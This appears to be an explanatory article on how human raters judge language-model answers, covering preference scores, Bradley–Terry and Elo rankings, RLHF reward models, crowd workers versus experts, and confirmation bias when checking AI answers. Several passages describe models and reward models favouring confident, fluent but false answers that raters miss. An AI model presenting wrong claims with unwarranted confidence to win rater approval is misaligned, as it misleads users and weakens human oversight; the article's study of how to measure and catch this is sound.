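# Why human raters can prefer confident, fluent answers to correct ones, and how to measure the effect

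## What a human preference score records

In human evaluation of language models, people judge answers from systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A rater, also called an annotator or labeler, reads one answer, or several answers to the same request, and gives an overall verdict. Researchers combine many verdicts into a preference score, a single number for how good people find an answer or a model. Developers use these scores to rank models and to train them to write answers that people like more.

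Both uses depend on raters preferring the better answer. That is true almost by definition for a birthday poem, but on a question about tax law or drug doses raters can prefer the worse answer, because they often miss factual errors and tend to favour a confident tone and smooth prose. The size of this problem depends partly on how researchers collect and use the ratings.

### Scores and choices

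The simplest method is the absolute rating, in which a rater scores each answer on a fixed scale. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers (raters hired online without a test of their subject knowledge) score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the raters thought important. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had about 40 contractors score overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer separate yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it contained made-up information.

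The alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two answers to one request and picks the better one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a free public website. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Ranking several answers collects many pairs at once. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per request, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise choices.

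Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports that choice. It analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that people vote "both are bad" by judging the better answer against a standard in their heads, which rises as they get used to better models (or they read more closely and notice more flaws). Picking one of two answers needs no such standard. The public log contains no prompt text, so harder questions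 might explain part of the rise, although it remained after controlling for language and difficulty. The study did not cover five-point scales, but a mark of 4 out of 5 also depends on a remembered standard, so it would be rash to compare such marks across years.

Comparisons don't measure how good either answer is in absolute terms. This matters a lot for factual accuracy, because a rater shown two false answers can still prefer one of them.

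### From choices to a ranking

To turn a pile of choices into a ranking, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that suits sports teams as well as chatbots. It gives each model i a strength θi and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

When two strengths are equal, the probability of winning is one half, and as the gap grows, the stronger side's probability approaches 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the strengths, so adding 10 to every θ changes nothing. To fit the formula, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

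Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A model rated D points above another has a win rate of p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it, so D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). If a model wins 60% of its comparisons with another, its odds of winning are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and its rating is 400 × log10(1.5) ≈ 70 points higher.

| Win rate | Difference in θ | Elo-style points |
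|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

Rating points can make modest differences look large. When Arena adopted the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, it rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57% for the March version. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It had previously used Elo, which updates a rating after every game because chess players improve and decline. Arena switched because a fixed model version does not change, so it could fit all of a version's votes at once.

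The formula also predicts the results of matches that never took place. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the rating gaps add up to about 140 points, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This works only to the extent that one number can represent a model's strength. A model that wins on code and loses on poetry gets a score that blends the two and changes with the mix of questions.

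### From choices to training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Ouyang and colleagues started from one, GPT-3. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may or may not respond to a question with an answer. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and please raters, which produces a post-trained model, the kind used in chatbots.

Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked answers from the models, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns one number, r, that predicts how much people would like the answer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the answering model so that its answers scored higher on r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation.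 This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons between the largest versions.

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with r(winner) − r(loser) in place of θi − θj. Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an early assistant this way at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they equate one unit of reward with about 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. An answer that scores one unit higher than another should win about 73% of the time.

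In Arena's early data, each model had about 8,000 votes on average, but in reward modelling each answer is compared with another only once, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). One vote is too little to estimate an answer's strength, so the answer's score has to come from features that it shares with other winners and losers. If confident wording is common among the winners, the reward will probably go up with it, whether or not the claims are true.

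A win rate also doesn't show why raters split. A figure of 60% may mean that every rater found the answers close, or that six raters in ten always want the longer answer and the other four never do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters judged each pair. Raters disagreed substantially about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where they chose between answers, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where they scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while made-up content and other errors were a cause in 14% and 24%. These causes are the researchers' interpretation, not the raters' own account, but they suggest that a good part of what a preference score averages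 over is taste. Reward models with standard training scored the two answers about as far apart on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

### A hedged right answer and a confident wrong one

Suppose someone asks whether Rome or New York is further north. One answer reads, "I think it's Rome, though the two are fairly close, so it may be worth checking a map." Another reads, "New York. It sits well to the north of Rome, which is why its winters are so much colder." Rome is further north by just over one degree of latitude.

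"I think" and "may be worth checking" are hedges, wording that marks a claim as uncertain. The New York answer has no hedges, so it is more assertive, meaning that its wording presents the claim more confidently. Both answers are fluent, which means they read smoothly. Assertiveness and fluency are properties of the wording, so an answer can have either one whether or not it is correct.

The New York answer contains a factual error, one of ten faults that Hosking and colleagues distinguished, along with being off topic, repeating itself and refusing a reasonable request. One group of crowd workers marked which of these faults appeared in each of 900 answers, and another group gave the same answers an overall score. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request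 lowered it much less. Because crowd workers marked the factual errors, the estimate leaves out any they missed.

A sensible person might pick the New York answer because they can judge its tone and polish just by reading it, while checking its claim means opening a map. For a legal or medical question, the check could take an hour. The New York answer also gives a reason, and the part about the winters is true. Hosking and colleagues expect raters to look for shortcuts and therefore rely on surface qualities. Instructions do not necessarily prevent this. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

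A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Raters marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters decide early that an answer is bad and then find errors to match. The same habit could favour answers that make a good first impression.

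Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reports that AI tools may now make things up less often, but that users struggle to catch the remaining errors, which come in polished, confident language. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* (March 2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania experiment with 359 participants, in which people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

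### Pleasing, helping and being honest

When a rater picks one of the two answers about Rome, the choice might measure whether the answer is pleasing, helpful, or honest. The following sections test how much these three measures differ.

Every preference score directly records how much an answer pleased the rater on reading it. Whether the answer helps depends on what the person who asked can do afterwards. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define a helpful system as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, asks for missing details and ideally redirects ill-informed requests. Raters often have to guess whether an answer is helpful. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not written the requests and could misread what the customer wanted.

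Askell and colleagues say an honest system should give accurate information, be calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and express its uncertainty without misleading anyone. By this standard, the hedges in the Rome answer are a merit if the doubt is real. Testing honesty strictly would mean comparing a model's output with what it "believes". Ouyang and colleagues had no way to determine that, so they measured truthfulness instead, which is whether the model's statements are true.

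Bai and colleagues discuss a written example in which helpfulness and honesty conflict. Someone asks how a US presidential election works. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent account of the Electoral College with wrong figures, including 270 as the total number of electors (the total is 538, and 270 is a majority). The first answer is honest but nearly useless. The researchers labelled it as the better one, but their reward models scored the second much higher.

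Raters in that project chose the "more helpful and honest" answer with a single click, so when the two qualities conflicted, each rater decided which to favor, and the data do not show what they decided. Ouyang and colleagues instead instructed raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training data collection, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It is therefore worth checking what raters were told to prefer before relying on a claim that they preferred one model to another.

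## Choosing raters: what crowd workers and experts catch

Whatever their instructions, raters can mark an answer down only for errors they notice. Their detection rate, d, is the share of factual errors they notice, and their false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accept as correct. The standard advice for raising d is to replace crowd workers with expert raters, people with professional or tested knowledge of the subject. This advice is mostly sound, but an expert, unlike a hurried crowd worker, usually reads the whole answer as well as knowing the subject, and careful reading alone is enough to catch some errors.

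### Crowd workers reading machine text

By 2021, language models could write paragraphs that passed for human prose, which gave researchers good reason to doubt crowd workers' judgments. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each read five passages (stories, local news or recipes) and guessed whether a person or a machine wrote each one. They guessed correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was the larger GPT-3.

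The workers also explained their guesses. In 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group, the researchers classed 47% of the reasons as being about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and 25% as being about content. They then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. The best one, three practice passages with the right answer explained, doubled the share of reasons about content to 50% but raised accuracy only to 55%. The workers were guessing who wrote each passage, not checking whether it was true, so these figures don't measure how often workers catch false claims. They do suggest that crowd workers pay more attention to form than to content by default.

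Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that many crowd workers barely read the text they were rating. They paid workers to score 200 short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance, with three workers per story, and compared the workers' scores with those of English teachers. The teachers' scores distinguished human stories from GPT-2's. The workers gave both kinds similar average scores unless they saw a human story and a machine story side by side.

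Mechanical Turk recorded that one worker spent an average of 360 seconds on each story. The researchers calculated a median of 13 seconds from the gaps between that worker's submissions, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. Dropping every worker with a median under 40 seconds removed about 42% of their ratings on average. The scores also varied from day to day. Equally qualified workers gave the same human-written stories an average of 3.71 for relevance on two days and 3.46 on a third.

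Researchers usually screen crowd workers by approval rate, the share of their past tasks that customers approved. But customers seldom reject work, and by one estimate 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of 98% or higher. When Karpinska and colleagues required a 99% rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from workers who were too fast. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a worker read the answers. Of the 45 papers that the same researchers surveyed, 32 did not report worker qualifications and 35 did not report pay.

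Studies more recent than those of GPT-2 and GPT-3 still report problems with crowd work. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check meant to be simple and easy to see, although the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots, offered a bonus for passing and spent almost £800. They concluded that crowd workers do not suit tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text labelling in general, not the rating of model answers. Its crowd workers agreed less with other human coders than language models did, although the researchers had blocked copying and pasting and screened for bots.

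### Errors that careful reading can find

A seeded error is a known mistake that researchers place in a text to see whether raters notice it. *LongEval* (2023) reports a qualification test that used summaries with seeded errors. Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master" qualification were right 62% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where guessing scores 50%. Freelancers from Upwork, a site for hiring professionals, were right 90% of the time.

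The freelancers also agreed with each other far more. Researchers usually measure agreement with a kappa statistic,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the share of cases on which raters agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd workers reached 0.15 and the freelancers 0.71.

These freelancers had professional writing experience. They didn't need subject expertise, because anyone can check a summary against its source text. The 28-point gap between the two groups therefore roughly reflects differences in care and reading skill, with little influence from subject knowledge.

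Medical calculations give a similar hint. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) compared how often non-experts and a language model agreed with experts about errors in worked calculations. The model agreed with the experts more often overall. But on precision errors, which people can spot without medical training, the non-experts agreed with the experts 93.5% of the time and the model only 79.4%.

Careful reading is not enough when the evidence lies outside the text. Most of the raters in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) were computer science graduate students, who had to judge answers on history, politics and biology. They could use Wikipedia, but said they struggled to assess correctness on unfamiliar topics and that subject experts would do better. They were educated and thought hard about the task, spending about two minutes on each pair of answers, so general education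 is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

Training raters is a middle course between using crowd workers and using experts. For *LFQA-E* (2024), the researchers hired ten people with a background or coursework in a relevant area and gave them a written guide. The raters could start only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 examples that the researchers had already labelled. They also had a reference answer to compare with, so they could judge answers by reading carefully instead of relying on their own knowledge. This method works only if someone who knows the subject has written the reference.

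### Errors that take subject knowledge

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers and experts judged the accuracy of answers, some of which contained deliberate factual errors. Based on the crowd workers' choices, short, correct answers scored 963 Elo points and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 51%, so the crowd workers were close to indifferent between them. The experts were good at identifying the factual errors, although they missed some. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes.

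In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied why experts prefer one answer to another. They hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. The experts made 260 choices between pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. Some pairs contained an answer from a version of GPT-3 and a popular human answer, and others contained two human answers.

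The researchers compared 50 of these justifications with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web pages. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowd workers. Crowd workers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups judged different questions and different models, so those differences may explain part of the gap. The WebGPT workers also judged accuracy mainly by checking whether the evidence documents supported a statement, which left much of an answer unchecked.

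Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to follow. That is reasonable for explanations aimed at beginners, but it means that expert preference scores also reward readable prose. Researchers who want experts to judge accuracy have to ask them about it separately.

The results for single fields rest on little data. Xu and colleagues had only one law expert, who preferred the GPT-3 answer in nine of ten comparisons, which is weak evidence about the quality of machine legal advice.

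### Programmers checking ChatGPT

Programming is a fairer test of expertise, because a programmer can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Two of the researchers checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, documentation and other online sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. (This study's figures come from the version published in 2024 and differ from those in the 2023 preprint.)

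They then recruited 12 programmers: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. Each saw questions from a set of eight, with ChatGPT's answer and a human answer in the same format and random order. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. The programmers had 20 minutes, could run code and search the web except for Stack Overflow, and completed about five questions each, for a total of 56 rated pairs.

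The 12 raters preferred the ChatGPT answer 34.82% of the time. They overlooked the misinformation in incorrect answers 39.34% of the time, so d, the rate at which they caught it, was about 61%. With so few judgements, the margin of error on d is at least ±12 percentage points. Seven of the raters said that ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77.27% were incorrect. About 63% would have been incorrect even if the programmers had ignored correctness, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were incorrect. The difference between the two percentages is based on only around 20 choices. On average, the programmers did see a difference in correctness, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21.

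Six of the programmers blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but their test covered only 12 people, who rated their own familiarity, and could easily have missed a real effect. Time may matter more than expertise. The researchers spent about 216 person-hours labeling the 517 answers, or roughly 25 minutes each, while the programmers had about four minutes for each pair of answers.

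### Rating an answer and following its advice

Lay people can rarely test a medical answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that people trust AI-generated medical answers more than their accuracy warrants.

Studies of trust use two easily confused designs. In a rating study, participants judge the answer. In an advice study, they solve a problem with the answer in front of them, and researchers score their solutions. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran an advice study, a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. When students saw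 misleading explanations, their confidence did not reliably separate their right diagnoses from their wrong ones. The University of Pennsylvania experiment in which people followed a chatbot's wrong advice 79.8% of the time was also an advice study.

Neither result measures how often people detect errors. A student may doubt an explanation but follow it for want of a better idea, or miss the error and still reach the right diagnosis from memory. Someone whose job is to find faults will probably also read more sceptically than someone who wants help. The 79.8% figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as the share of errors that raters miss. The trial is still relevant to choosing raters, because misleading explanations lowered accuracy even among medical students, who have some exposure to the subject but are not experts.

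### Where experts disagree and what they miss

Experts also disagree with each other. In fields where Xu and colleagues had more than one expert, κ ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They argue that the experts disagreed because they weighed completeness, accuracy and clarity differently when they had to give one overall verdict, not because any of them had failed.

Raters still disagree when the verdict is split into specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer to a health question met one stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35% of cases. Nearly every case had just two raters, so κ is roughly 0.36.

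Hiring different physicians would not have helped much. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of judging within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that the physician had judged, and they warn that the test was too weak to rule out an effect. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation, so better questions would reduce the disagreement without ending it.

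How often expert raters agree depends on the task. Physicians in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) scored the same answers against the same rubric and agreed 77% of the time on *NEJM* Healer cases and 88% on emergency-room cases. Agreement can be nearly perfect when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient. Their agreement was κ = 0.936. Raters can see in the text whether a model gave in, but judging whether an answer is good requires weighing many things at once.

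Raw agreement can also mislead. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) often agreed about two small models whose answers were mostly wrong, but their agreement was lower after correcting for chance (κ). Two raters who each say "wrong" at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of answers. A report on rater agreement should therefore give both the raw percentage and κ.

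Raters can also agree and still miss errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the researchers themselves rechecked an existing dataset in which people had labelled summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with a source text, reviewing possible errors suggested by a language model. Of 500 summaries labelled "consistent", 128 contained factual inconsistencies. In some cases the researchers could not decide whether a suggestion was an error. Researchers who report d can only count misses among the errors they know about, so if their list is incomplete, the true d is probably lower than the one they publish.

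Using several raters per answer can help, depending on how researchers combine their ratings. Suppose each rater spots a given error with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote among three raters then catches it 65% of the time, slightly more often than one rater alone. Rechecking every answer that at least one of the three flagged would catch 94%, but would also produce more false alarms. If each rater spots the error only 40% of the time, the majority vote catches it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. The 94% is optimistic because a persuasive error tends to fool several people at once.

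### What experts cost

Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.20 per story. The trained raters for *LFQA-E* received $2 per question, which covered four to six comparisons, or $0.33 to $0.50 per comparison. Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 per question, or $845 for all 260 judgements. By these figures, an expert judgement costs about 16 times as much as a crowd worker's, but $3.25 still looks cheap.

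Xu's experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, so their pay per question came to between $6.50 and $13 an hour, and few practising physicians or lawyers would work at that rate. Kabir and colleagues needed a similar amount of time, 25 minutes per answer. At that pace, two experts who each check 500 answers need a total of over 400 hours, which costs about $42,000 at $100 an hour. If a study reports expert review of thousands of answers on a small budget, its experts probably had only a few minutes for each answer and could have missed a lot.

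### Matching raters to questions

A workable rule is to choose raters by where the evidence against a wrong answer lies.

| Where the evidence lies | Who should rate | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| In the reader's own reaction (tone, clarity, taste) | People like the intended readers, including crowd workers | Real reading times; show answers side by side |
| In material the rater has in front of them (a source text, arithmetic, a reference answer) | Careful non-experts who have passed a test with seeded errors | Whether the material covers every claim |
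| In knowledge or sources outside the page (law, medicine, science, most code) | Experts in that subject, at least two per answer | Minutes per answer; ask about accuracy separately |
| In a judgement on which experts differ | Several experts, with narrow yes-or-no criteria and full context | Report how they split, not only the majority |

Crowd ratings support narrower conclusions than the crowd row suggests. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work that found usefulness very hard to assess with crowd workers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rated the empathy of messages more generously than experts did, and the median κ between the two groups was 0.33. Even for tone, crowd ratings should be treated only as a measure of what that crowd liked.

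It is better to measure d directly than to infer it from credentials or approval rates. Before the main study, researchers can mix answers with seeded errors into a trial batch and count how many each group of raters flags. With 50 seeded errors and a true d of 0.6, the estimate will usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true value, and with 200 it will usually be within about 7. The batch should also include correct answers, since a rater who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

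Most question sets mix several of these rows, such as poems, tax questions and bug reports. It helps to sort the questions by row before hiring raters and to report preference scores separately for each row.

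## Setting the time, tools and questions for checking

Even a well-chosen rater needs time to look for errors, sources to check the answer against and a place on the form to report what they find. The researcher decides whether to provide these, whether to tell raters who wrote each answer and whether to reward careful checking.

### Time to check

A short time limit lowers the detection rate because raters miss errors when they don't have time to open the sources. Limits vary a lot between studies. Wen and colleagues, whose experiment is described later, allowed 3 or 10 minutes depending on the task.

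Raters with plenty of time also miss a lot. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had OpenAI's contractors list the faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had put there on purpose and tried to hide. There was no time limit, and the instructions asked raters to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, although the source text was in front of them. (The instructions also told them to read only as much of the source as they needed, which can't have helped.)

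*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than a language model did. After reading the reviews, the researchers attributed the misses first to how brief the reviews were, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular Python libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. Reviewers need enough time, but having it doesn't ensure that they search thoroughly. Piloting two or three time limits and comparing d is a better way to choose one than guessing how long a careful person would need.

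### Looking things up after reading the answer

When the evidence against a claim isn't in the answer, the obvious remedy is to let raters search the web. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when people have already read a model's answer. The paper is part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can check models that know more than they do.

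Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped. But on a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.52 messages on average, compared with 5.60 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This gives better results than the person or the model alone as long as each knows things that the other doesn't, but it involves no checking, and the gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are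 only correlational evidence, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations. On a reading test about long stories, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand, the number of messages made no difference.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked 192 people, recruited through the website Prolific, four questions each on specialised subjects. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time.

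The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork who had already completed a small trial version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each of a question's two possible answers was correct. They then read an answer with supporting arguments from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and gave a new probability. After about 20 minutes of web research without AI tools, they gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

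Participants who had the list did no better than those without it. They were right 73% of the time, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Among the 67 people in the first of two waves, those with the list did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. The quality of the suggestions was probably part of the problem. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

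GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers and skipping about 16 hours of research each. On average, the research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants were more confident in its answer after their research than before. Their confidence rose less on these questions than on the ones GPT-4 got right, so the research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

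Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The weight this deserves depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 75% of the time, and that laypeople who search find evidence against one in five of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Finding nothing should then raise their confidence from 75% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%. Someone who becomes nearly certain after finding nothing has made the mistake that the researchers call confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

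A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and was right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show that reading the answer first does harm, and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random. Having raters research the question before they see the answer is still worth testing. A quick guess beforehand is not enough, since all 106 participants had made one.

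The researchers say their null result applies only to the simple methods they tried, and that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or the questions are easier. However, raters in most preference studies also read a fluent answer before deciding whether to check it.

### Asking about accuracy, and allowing "I can't tell"

A single overall score doesn't show whether a rater checked the facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked raters only about the facts, showing them one sentence at a time from answers by Google's Gemini model. Raters labeled each sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. They could search the web, and rated about 25 sentences an hour. Their labels matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six raters per sentence raised this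 to 80.6%. The researchers used sentences instead of whole answers because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for single sentences. However, this method can't catch an answer that misleads by leaving something out.

The form also had a "Can't confidently assess" button, but the instructions discouraged raters from using it, and the researchers counted each use as an incorrect rating. That is reasonable when measuring how often raters are right, but it would be a mistake in a preference study, because a rater who can't tell and has to choose will probably go by tone or polish. If a third of the raters choose "can't tell" for the tax questions, the study needs different raters for those questions.

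Putting an "I don't know" option on the form doesn't ensure that people use it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could get advice from a language model that the researchers had chosen because it was almost always wrong on these questions.

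Without the model, participants declined to answer 36% of the time in the first experiment and 44% in its replication. With it, they declined 6% and 3% of the time. The rate also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the advice simply appeared on the screen. In the groups without money at stake, people with access to the advice were right 9.2% of the time, against 27.5% for people without it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 for people with access and 29.6 for people without it.

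This was an advice study, so its percentages don't carry over to raters. All the questions were about films, and nobody has tested whether the drop is as large when the advice is usually right. But a rater always has an answer on the screen, much like the participants who got advice without asking for it. It therefore seems sensible to ask raters how well they know the subject before they see the answer.

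A confidence scale may also discourage people from answering "I don't know". In the one experiment that asked for confidence after each question, people without the model declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 32% in the next experiment, which had no scale. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the scale encouraged guessing, but they also changed other things between the two experiments.

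### Paying for correct judgements

In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants $0.10 for each correct answer, took away $0.10 for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer. When paid this way, people with access to the model asked for its advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in one experiment), and their share of correct answers rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. They still declined at most 8% of the time, though most of their answers lost them money.

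The payment scheme determines when it makes sense for raters to guess. If a correct answer earns b and a wrong one loses c, answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above c / (b + c), which is one half when b and c are equal. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always makes sense. Researchers who want honest "can't tell" responses therefore have to penalize errors or pay a little for admitting ignorance.

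In the longer version of their paper *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues report paying freelancers $17.50 per question and offering those in the second wave another $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions. People in the second wave could also research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Participants without the list of research questions were right 74% of the time in both waves, so the bonus did not visibly improve their accuracy, although the researchers had not assigned people to waves at random. In the preliminary experiment, telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect either, but that bonus depended on how well an AI system performed when it imitated their questioning, so it rewarded care only very indirectly.

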